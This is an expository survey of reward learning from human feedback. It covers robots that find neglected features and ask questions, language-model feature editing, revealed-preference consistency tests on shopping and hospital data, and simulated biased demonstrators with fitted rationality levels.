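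The new method corrects the prior before the robot asks any questions. It approximates the posterior from the demonstrations with a bell curve and edits it feature by feature. It keeps the estimates for well-taught features and gives neglected features a flat prior, so that only the answers determine their weights. Features that a language model labels irrelevant get weights close to zero. These edits concentrate the robot's uncertainty on the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions selects trajectories that differ in those features.

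The researchers simulated two scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractions, and tested every choice of one or two neglected features. On average, the corrected prior gave 13.0% more reward than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. When the detector wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded a good estimate and did worse at first, until the person's answers compensated for the loss.

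The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when answering. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. A person who looks only at the laptop can indicate that farther from it is better, but not how much tilt they would accept in exchange. As their answers accumulate, the laptop's weight grows. The length of the weight vector cannot exceed 1, so if the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the vector of the other weights has a length of at most 0.44.

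Another 12 people answered ten questions per task, with and without the corrected prior and with and without the explanation. The robot again had the correct diagnosis. The prior and the explanation each improved reward significantly on its own (p = 0.003 and p = 0.001), by about the same amount, and using both worked best. The effects were large and consistent across participants. Ten questions may have been too few for the later decline to appear, although one participant already wondered how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

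### Why spread cannot reveal a missing feature

Both studies gave the robot every relevant feature, so neither tested whether the detector can reveal that one is missing. It probably can't, because its formula computes variances only for listed features and so can never identify an unlisted one.

The detector could still raise an alarm indirectly when a feature is missing, as it was when people guided a cup around their own bodies and the robot had no feature for this. If the distance to the laptop varied randomly across their paths, the detector would flag that distance, and the robot would ask for demonstrations about something they didn't care about. If avoiding their bodies also meant avoiding the laptop, the distance would vary little and the detector would treat it as adequately taught. An estimate of situational confidence would be low in at least the first case, which would suggest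 that the robot's list of features was incomplete, so the two signals complement each other.

The method can itself leave out features that matter to the person. A language model first decides which features matter, so that the robot doesn't ask about every fork and apple on the table. It is instructed to reject a feature unless a typical person would expect clearly bad results from ignoring it. If someone has an unusual reason to keep the robot away from the fork, the May version drops that feature before the detector runs. The October version only pulls the feature's weight towards zero, which leaves some room for the person's answers to correct it.

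### Teaching the robot a new feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had the robot ask the person for traces of a new feature when its confidence was low. A neural network then learned a value for every state by applying the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of states, on the assumption that the feature is stronger in the state that comes earlier in the trace. A trace of 39 states, the average length in their robot experiments, contains 741 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of data.

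Twelve people with technical backgrounds each used a simulated arm to give ten traces for three features. Their features were much closer to the true ones than random features were, and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.0964). Rewards built on them were also more accurate than rewards that a neural network learned directly from expert demonstrations. However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach, whereas someone who stops a robot because its movement makes them uncomfortable may not know what to trace.

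The new feature can depend only on what the robot measures. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The 2020 network had no input for whether a cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both.

### What language adds

Language lets a person or a program name a feature that isn't on the robot's list. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a person's demonstration and the robot's best attempt under its current reward. The language model suggested a feature that would explain the difference and wrote code to compute that feature. The robot then relearned its reward weights, and the cycle repeated until its trajectory was similar enough to the demonstration.

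When a simulated robot had to avoid a laptop on the way to a new goal, this method achieved 0.90 of the possible reward, compared with 0.53 when the language model listed all the features at once without seeing a demonstration and 0.40 when the robot learned from raw positions. When the robot had to keep its distance from a person, the method did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward itself (0.66 against 0.67). Deciding when to stop was easier than it would be in practice, because the program compared the trajectories using the true features, which a real robot would not have.

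In October 2026, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* introduced FLEX, which edits the list of features in response to typed corrections. If someone writes that the robot must not spill coffee on their laptop, a language model can add a feature for the laptop, generalise it to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as distance to a bowl. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the features' weights.

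The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on a simulated grid. One could only add features, another started with a long list of features and could only mask them, and the third asked a language model to rewrite the list in a single step. The table shows the share of the possible reward each method achieved.

| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only | Mask only | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
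| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so the methods with a single operation were bound to do poorly. The free rewrite is the fairer comparison, and its results were erratic. In a separate test with 105 trials per operation, the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error.

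Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm over five rounds with each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Differences in ease of use were not significant.

FLEX doesn't detect errors itself, so it depends on the person to notice them. In one round of the study's example sequence, a phone lies on top of a laptop. The robot has a feature only for the laptop, but it avoids both objects, so the person sees nothing to correct. The error becomes visible once someone takes the laptop away. FLEX also ignores any information about weights in a correction, such as a request to stay even further away. It relies on a language model's common sense, which is a poor guide to unusual preferences.

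In *Masked IRL* (2025), a reward network that simply received the language instruction as an extra input could still learn accidental patterns in the demonstrations. Training that used the instruction to mark irrelevant parts of the state did as well or better throughout.

### What asking costs the person

Comparing two trajectories takes less physical effort than guiding an arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the October study rated the physical demand of answering questions with explanations at 3.8. People in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after explanations rated the physical demand of that task at 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload was rated 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.205).

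Explanations reduced the workload of answering questions, with ratings of about 17 compared with 25 without them, but had no significant effect on the workload of giving demonstrations. People did not clearly prefer explanations, either. In the May study, five of the 12 participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's planned movement, and two preferred a request without comment. One who liked seeing the movement found it easier to make a small change to an existing path.

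Ten questions were enough to noticeably repair the reward model when the robot had a short list of features and knew which one was in doubt. Less structured problems can need far more. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random questions to predict preferences with 10% error. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and a method that also looked ahead reduced it to 413. A learner that assumed a linear reward never reached 10% error, even with the best questions, because no set of weights could represent the preferences accurately enough.

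To save the person effort when a feature varies widely, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all, and request demonstrations only if the answer is yes.

### When the answers have the same fault

Asking again helps if the original problem affects the answers less than it affected the demonstrations. Someone who forgot about the laptop can attend to it when the robot mentions it, and someone whose wrist was too stiff to steer around it can still point to the better of two paths. But suppose a person wrongly believes the cup is empty and carries it close to the laptop every time. The distance to the laptop then varies little, so the detector classes that distance as well taught, and the corrected prior keeps the false estimate. Even if the robot does ask, the person will choose the path that passes close to the laptop.

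The user studies could not reveal this problem because the people who answered had not caused the original error. In the October study of questions, a simulated demonstrator had neglected the feature. In the May study, the earlier demonstrations were the same for everyone. The researchers also told participants what the robot should care about and reminded them before each condition. A person at home may still hold the same mistaken belief, or forget the same thing again, when they answer.

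The way a robot asks can also change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied people who compared short clips of behaviour. People can judge a clip by the points collected in it or by how far each decision falls short of the best one available. These standards can favour different clips, and a learner that assumes the wrong one may infer a wrong reward. Training people to use a given standard brought their answers close to it, but for one standard the effect disappeared when they applied it to a new task. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some standards and settings. Such training can correct a mismatch the designer knows about, but the person in the earlier example would still not know that the cup is full.

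Choosing the most informative questions can make a bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) examines language models that stand in for human judges. A judge's errors may balance out over an ordinary sample of questions but not over the sample that the learner selects. For example, a judge might favour long answers to coding questions and short answers to history questions. With an even mix of the two, the learner would see no overall preference for length. But if it was more uncertain about history and so asked mainly history questions, it would learn that people like short answers.

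## Tests of whether any reward explains recorded choices

Supermarket receipts and hospital records show what people chose, but the analyst usually can't go back and question those people. The analyst can still check whether any reward could explain the choices. Economists have long done this under the name of revealed preference, and they call the reward a utility function.

### A contradiction between two purchases

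Suppose someone buys only apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and they buy one apple and two pears for 5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and they buy two apples and one pear, again for 5. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only 4.

On Monday they could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining 1 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better, they must strictly prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. Their choice on Tuesday implies the opposite, so no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can explain both purchases.

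A longer chain of purchases can also contain a contradiction. Choosing basket A when basket B cost no more reveals that the person considers A at least as good as B. The person violates the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if a chain of such choices leads from A to B and they also chose B when A was strictly cheaper. By Afriat's theorem (1967), some increasing utility function explains a finite list of purchases exactly when the list satisfies GARP.

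The theorem also provides a practical test. The analyst looks for a utility φₖ for each basket k and a positive number λₖ, the value of a little extra money on that day, such that for every pair of baskets s and k

φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ · (cost of basket s at day k's prices − amount spent on day k)

For the fruit, with Monday as day 1 and Tuesday as day 2, this gives φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive. If the person had bought one apple and three pears on Tuesday, the inequalities would hold with φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1 and both λs equal to 1. The analyst could then build a utility function from these numbers, although many other functions would fit the choices equally well.

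Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents this test as a form of IRL. Classical IRL assumes that the person maximises some reward and tries to find it, whereas Afriat's theorem first establishes whether such a reward exists. The test needs no list of weighted features, because it covers every increasing utility function of the goods. If the choices fail the test, better weights won't help. Either the person was not maximising a stable utility, or something that mattered to them is missing from the record.

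### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Almost everyone makes inconsistent choices occasionally, so economists usually report how far the choices are from passing the test. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, or efficiency index for short. To compute it, the analyst counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost at most a share e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradictions remain.

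In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 4 from a budget of 5, or 0.8 of the budget. If e is above 0.8, both rejected baskets still count as strictly cheaper and the contradiction remains. At 0.8 they only just count as affordable, and someone who likes the two baskets equally could have made both choices. The efficiency index is therefore 0.8.

An index of 1 does not guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a contradiction may depend on a rejected basket that cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Lowering e even slightly then removes the comparison. Exact ties are rare when prices vary continuously.

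A bigger problem is that careless people can pass the test. In the fruit example, a person's choices contradict each other only if, on both days, they spend less than a third of the budget on whichever fruit is cheaper. Someone who divided the money at random would do that one time in nine, so they would pass 89% of the time.

More goods make the test weaker still. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two purchases in which 82% of all possible behaviour passes with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided relative prices stay within limits and keep varying. This happens because a contradiction requires a basket weighted heavily towards particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among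 many goods spread it thinly. More purchases, or prices chosen to expose contradictions, make the test stricter, but Crawford and Tian find that they only slow its weakening as goods are added.

### How consistent real shoppers are

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, applied the test to 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, using each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The same people also took part in a 22-round experiment. In each round, they divided tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out.

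The average efficiency index was 0.946 for the groceries and 0.941 for the token experiment. Only 15.5% of the shoppers made grocery choices with no contradictions, compared with 28.2% in the experiment. Both averages are far above what random choices would produce. When the researchers simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random, only 6.2% of the grocery scores exceeded 0.9.

In a stricter comparison, the researchers kept each shopper's monthly budgets but shuffled the shares spent on meat and vegetables between months, up to 10,000 times. At the 5% significance level, 77% of people made more consistent choices in the experiment than shuffling produced, but only 23% did in the supermarket. At the 1% level, the supermarket figure fell to 5%, which is lower than the share of shoppers with no contradictions. For many people, even having no contradictions was therefore weak evidence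 that they were maximising anything. The test is unfair to someone who spends nearly the same share on meat every month, because shuffling hardly changes their choices.

People who made consistent choices with the tokens were no more consistent than others when buying groceries. This complicates an earlier finding. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) treats consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions, and reports a large experiment in which one standard deviation more consistency went with 15–19% more household wealth. The consistency score may well capture something useful, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't measure a general level of care that people bring to every choice. There is therefore little reason to reuse a β estimated from one kind of choice when learning from another.

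Some of the apparent inconsistency came from circumstances that the test leaves out. For example, shoppers favoured vegetables more in spring. Within one season, the average index was at least 0.995. Pooling spring with autumn lowered it by 0.012, compared with 0.009 when the researchers split the same purchases at random (p = 0.005). The effect is small, but an analyst who ignored the season would have mistaken a change in taste for an error by the shoppers.

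### Errors in the record

The record can also be wrong. A scale may misread the weight of the apples, so a contradiction in the record may come from the scale's error rather than the shopper's choices. Krishnamurthy describes a test that allows for such errors if the analyst knows their distribution.

The analyst first finds T\*, the smallest allowance that removes every contradiction when added to each cost comparison. In the fruit example T\* is 1, because each rejected basket was cheaper by 1. The analyst then simulates measurement errors many times and records M for each simulation, the largest amount by which the errors distort any comparison. If M is at least T\* in 20% of the simulations, errors could easily have produced the contradiction. If this happens in only 1%, the analyst rejects the idea that the person was maximising a utility function.

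With a threshold of 5%, this procedure wrongly rejects a true maximiser at most 5% of the time. If the true choices were consistent, an allowance as large as the actual distortion would make the recorded ones consistent too, so T\* can't exceed M. Krishnamurthy's theorem also states the converse, that the true choices were consistent whenever T\* is at most M, but this doesn't follow, because errors can hide a contradiction as well as create one. He also gives an algorithm that adjusts the prices so that the test is less likely to miss someone who isn't maximising. It can't be used on old receipts, but would help an analyst who can still run an experiment.

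### Careless doctors or a missing measurement

Hospital records often leave out things the doctor could see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and the doctors always choose correctly. But the data set doesn't include blood pressure, so the patients look identical in it, though 75% received B and 25% received A.

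Ordinary IRL would infer that B is better and that the quarter of decisions that chose A were mistakes. A Boltzmann model would fit these proportions perfectly, with B worth about 1.1 more than A at β = 1. But the doctors may equally have known something that the data set leaves out. This second explanation is more plausible if the analyst trusts the doctors' judgment more than the completeness of the data.

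Benac and colleagues put their faith in the doctors and estimate how much information would have to be missing. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, gives each trajectory n (one patient's stay, for example) a hidden context zₙ, which can change the reward for that trajectory only. The problem is to

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ over all zₙ and θ, subject to Σₙ,ₜ −log π\*(aₙₜ | zₙ, xₙₜ) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the information recorded at time t, aₙₜ is the action taken, and π\* is the near-optimal policy for a reward with parameters θ. The constraint requires the policy to give the recorded actions a high enough probability, and a smaller ζ makes it stricter. If every zₙ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary IRL. If zₙ listed everything the doctor did, it would explain the actions perfectly but would not be informative.

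The size of zₙ means nothing if the reward can multiply it by an arbitrary factor, since a tiny context with a huge multiplier has the same effect as a large one. Benac and colleagues therefore fix how it enters the reward:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

The base reward r̄ is the same for all trajectories. Each κ is a bell-shaped function centred on a point μₖ in the space of recorded measurements, and zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is the bonus or penalty for action a near that point. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers. The method counts each number once per trajectory, so a lasting fact about a patient adds the same amount to the size whether it affects one decision or ten.

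### The two training phases

In the first phase, the program sets every zₙ to zero and learns the base reward, along with a network that estimates each action's long-run value. It minimises

−Σ log π(a | x, z = 0) + λ · (inconsistency between rewards and long-run values)

The second term penalises values that do not equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what came next. Without this term, the network could imitate the doctors using values that are not based on any reward.

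The second phase freezes the base reward and learns the hidden contexts, the positions of the bumps and an adjusted value network. It minimises

−Σ log π(a | x, zₙ) + λ · (inconsistency) + α · (size of the contexts) + η · (change in the values at z = 0)

The last term keeps the network's values close to those from the first phase when there is no hidden context. Any improvement should therefore come from the contexts, which should account only for what the recorded measurements cannot.

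Benac and colleagues use a Boltzmann policy with β of about 3.3. In the blood-pressure case, the first phase would then learn that B's reward is higher by about 0.33, which reproduces the 75% of choices that went to B. Suppose the second phase must give each recorded treatment a probability of 95%, which requires its reward to be 0.88 higher than the other treatment's. The context must then have a size of 1.21 for patients who received A and 0.55 for those who received B, for an average of about 0.72 across all patients.

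A smaller answer is possible. If the base reward favoured B by 0.88, patients who received B would need no context, those who received A would need 1.77, and the average would be 0.44. The original problem allows this solution because the reward and the contexts are chosen together, but freezing the reward rules it out. The reported sizes are therefore more useful for comparing data sets under the same settings than as literal minimums.

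### Results on navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of brain-tumour treatment and real intensive-care records. In navigation, the learner saw only the agent's position, while the agent also knew whether to turn left or right. In the tumour simulator, an expert decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy, and the researchers hid some of the patient's measurements from the learner. The records covered 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

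The table shows how often each method's policy matched the recorded action. For navigation, it counts only the places where the hidden information matters.

| Task | What was hidden or shown | Ordinary IRL | With hidden context | Average size of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One turn hidden | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Two turns, always the same way | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
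| Navigation | Two independent turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one measurement shown | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Two measurements and month shown | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Only month shown | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements shown | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and uninformative measurements shown | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
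| Intensive care | Only time shown | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Context size varied as expected with the amount of hidden information. Two turns that always go the same way require one hidden fact, as a single turn does, and the contexts are about the same size. Two independent turns require two facts and a context more than twice as large. In intensive care, uninformative measurements barely changed the context size, whereas the full set more than halved it. The method also located where information was missing in the cancer simulator, where the largest contexts were near the months in which ordinary IRL predicted the expert's decisions worst.

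The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because the program fits each context to the same actions it then has to match. In intensive care it used 30 bumps and four possible actions, so each stay had 120 adjustable numbers for about 60 hourly decisions. A good match is unsurprising even though the penalty on size keeps most of these numbers small. Nobody knows how much the clinicians saw but did not record, so the real data can show only that the size falls when the learner is given more information.

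None of the experiments included a careless demonstrator with a complete record. If the doctors in the blood-pressure case had picked A at random for a quarter of their patients, the data set would have had the same proportions and the method would have found the same contexts. The size indicates how much information must be missing if the doctors were near-optimal, but it can't establish that they were near-optimal.

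### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The most direct evidence is the missing measurement. Suppose the hospital can recover blood pressure from paper charts for a few hundred patients. If the doctors were using it, only patients with low pressure will have received A, whereas if they were careless, about a quarter of the patients in each group will have received it.

Repeated decisions can also help show why a treatment was chosen. If every doctor on every shift gives a particular patient treatment A, the reason probably lies with the patient. If one doctor gives A to nearly everyone, the choice is more likely to be that doctor's habit. Random slips should not depend on the patient or the doctor.

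The outcomes of the decisions are a third source of evidence. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) studies New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge who releases someone with a bad record may be making a mistake, or may have learned something reassuring in the courtroom. Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and private information can justify any pattern of decisions.

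Two assumptions make mistakes detectable. One is that certain facts, such as whether a defendant has missed court before, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not how much risk the judge will accept. The other is a limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released. Rambachan gets this limit by comparing judges, which is possible because the city assigns cases to them almost at random.

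Suppose that 40% of the defendants a judge released from one group failed to appear in court, while at most 30% of those the same judge detained from another group would have done so. The releases imply that the judge accepts risks up to at least 40%, but the detentions imply that the judge refuses risks above 30%. No private information about the defendants can explain this inconsistency. A test of this kind found that at least 20% of the judges tested made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear.

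If the doctors were using blood pressure to choose treatments, the patients who received A would have done worse on B, but if they were choosing carelessly, most of those patients would have done better on B. The records don't show how those patients would have done on B, but if patients reach doctors more or less at random, comparing doctors who often use A with those who rarely do can narrow the possibilities.

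### Consistent mistakes

If choices pass a test of this kind, some reward fits them, but the person may not want what that reward describes. Someone who always spends half their money on apples and half on pears, purely from habit, will never violate GARP, because their purchases are exactly what a person would buy to maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't tell from the purchases alone whether they come from habit or preference.

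Such rules of thumb seem to be common. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 302 people, about a quarter chose a near-even split whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this when dividing money between two risky accounts, 45% also did it when dividing money between themselves and a stranger, compared with 20% of the others. Chen and colleagues think a shared rule of thumb explains this better than a link between attitudes to risk and generosity. They also cite work by Ariely and colleagues on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant number sways how much people will pay for something, but their choices are still consistent with one another because they respond sensibly to changes in quantity and quality.

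A shopper whose choices are consistent can still waste money. Chen and colleagues give an example, restated here with fruit. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, someone buys two pears for 4. When apples cost 2 and pears 1, they buy three apples and a pear for 7. These choices satisfy GARP because the second basket would have cost 5 on the first occasion, more than the 4 they spent. But if they had bought each basket on the other occasion, they would have got the same fruit for 7 instead of 11. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a similar case.

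Minimum-perturbation IRL also fails to detect a bias that all the demonstrators share. Suppose every doctor wrongly believes that treatment A is dangerous for patients over 70, and the data set includes age. The first phase will learn a reward that penalises A for older patients and matches the doctors' decisions perfectly. The second phase will therefore find nothing missing, and a machine trained on that reward will withhold A from older patients who need it.

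## Simulated demonstrators: fitting or learning the human model

Researchers can test a reward learner on a simulated demonstrator, a program whose reward and bias they choose. They let the program act, then compare the reward the learner infers with the one they chose. They can't make this comparison with hospital records, because nobody knows what the doctors really wanted, so they can't detect a bias that all the doctors share.

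Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give two reasons for not using volunteers. First, an experimenter can't assign someone a single bias, since people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Second, the experimenter would need to know what the volunteers truly want, and could only infer that from their behaviour or reports by using another human model. If that model were wrong, the measured error would be wrong too.

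### Biases as changes to a planning equation

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state to someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the outcomes of the best action. Each simulated bias changes one part of this equation.

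| Part changed | Bias | How the simulated person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Gives losses more weight than gains |
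| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |

In the main experiment, demonstrators with these biases acted in 20 randomly generated environments, and the learner calculated an exact posterior over 64 possible rewards. The researchers measured the learner's log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward. A learner that ignores the behaviour gives every reward a probability of 1/64, so its log loss is 4.2. If watching the demonstrator lowers the probability of the true reward to 0.1%, the log loss rises to 6.9.

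With a correct human model, watching the demonstrator can't increase the learner's expected log loss. But when the learner assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 and the demonstrator had a different bias, the loss could be higher than if the learner had ignored the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the demonstrator considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

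Assuming an approximately correct bias was often enough to avoid most of this harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The assumed type could also be slightly wrong. Some demonstrators ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while others discounted the future too steeply. A learner that mistook either kind of short-sightedness for the other still did significantly better than the Boltzmann learner.

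Chan and colleagues also found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more than a rational one if the learner knows the bias. They simulated a driver merging into a lane between two other cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 it would get by guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high, and the log loss fell to 0.690. The learner was given the exact planning horizon, which it would not have for a real driver.

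### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

The Boltzmann learner in those comparisons had a fixed β of 10, so some of the harm may have come from too much confidence in the demonstrator. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether a better value of β helps. They estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, because someone who struggles to steer a robot may still be good at judging which of two paths is better.

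In a calibration phase, the researchers give the demonstrator four known rewards, collect five pieces of feedback for each, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. The learner then uses this β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. The simulations used a grid of coloured squares, with a reward for each of four colours. Regret was 0 if the learner did as well as it would have with the true reward and 1 if it did no better than moving at random.

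When the demonstrators were Boltzmann choosers, fitting β worked almost as well as knowing it. The default of β = 1 did much worse with very noisy demonstrators. Underestimating β barely affected regret, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side. If a person chooses an option whose reward is 1 lower than the best option's, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 but about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 will nearly rule out the true reward after a single such choice.

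Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low β does no harm when the person is optimal. They argue that the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any β. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann model, and the claim is false in general. If someone picks tea over coffee, a reward that favours tea by 2 always has a higher likelihood than one that favours it by 1, whichever reward is true. The advice to err towards a low β therefore depends on the simulations and on the argument about slips.

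These results don't contradict the theorem that a wrong β still leads to the right ranking of policies. The theorem assumes that the learner has a complete record of the policy and can compensate for the wrong β by rescaling the reward. Here the learner had five pieces of feedback and could not rescale, because all the rewards it considered had the same length.

The researchers then gave the demonstrators biases that the learner did not know about. These demonstrators all also had Boltzmann noise with β = 1, exactly the learner's default value. Fitting β still reduced regret for short-sighted demonstrators and for those with the extremal bias, because a lower or higher β can partly make up for a bias missing from the learner's model. For demonstrators with both biases, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 when the learner knew the biases.

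Fitting β did not help with optimistic demonstrators. The best β varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks did not suit a new reward. When the optimism or pessimism was extreme, no reward fitted the behaviour well at any β, which a test of fit could detect. Extreme short-sightedness was harder to detect because the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour well. It fitted about equally well for every reward in the sample, so the learner could not tell which one was true.

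β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. A demonstration can be very informative because the person chooses from so many paths, but a noisy person will often produce one that reveals little. A comparison restricts the person to two options that the learner has picked to be informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback.

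### One bad demonstration among hundreds of answers

Using several kinds of feedback might protect a learner from a wrong noise level in one of them. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a neural network that learns a single reward from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so the assumed noise levels effectively set the weights and nobody has to choose them by hand.

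The researchers made the feedback much noisier than the learner assumed. For example, the learner assumed β = 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1. The table shows scores on two grids before and after this change. A score of 100 is near-optimal and 0 is random.

| Feedback with the wrong noise level | Cliff grid: alone | Cliff grid: with the other three | Sparse-reward grid: alone | Sparse-reward grid: with the other three |
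|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | – | 100 → 43 | – | 100 → 50 |

The other kinds of feedback made up for bad preferences, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations, even though the learner had just one demonstration alongside 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops. At β = 10, the learner treats each of the many actions in a demonstration as a careful choice, so a single careless path can outweigh hundreds of reasonable answers. On a third grid, performance fell less, from 95 to 73.

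Some of the protection probably came from having more data. In a separate test without wrong noise levels, Baur and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback constant, and combining all four kinds did clearly worse than preferences alone on two of the three grids. The errors in the main test were also mostly random, and independent across the kinds of feedback. But if someone wrongly believed a cliff was safe, their demonstrations, preferences and ratings could all be wrong in the same way.

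### Learning how the demonstrator plans

A fitted β can only describe how noisy someone's choices are. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planning process from data, so that nobody would have to specify the bias in advance. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward as inputs and outputs a policy.

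Their first method needs tasks where the reward is known, and trains the network on them until it reproduces the demonstrator's actions. It then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did. The second method has no known rewards, so it assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Both methods assume the demonstrator plans the same way on all similar tasks.

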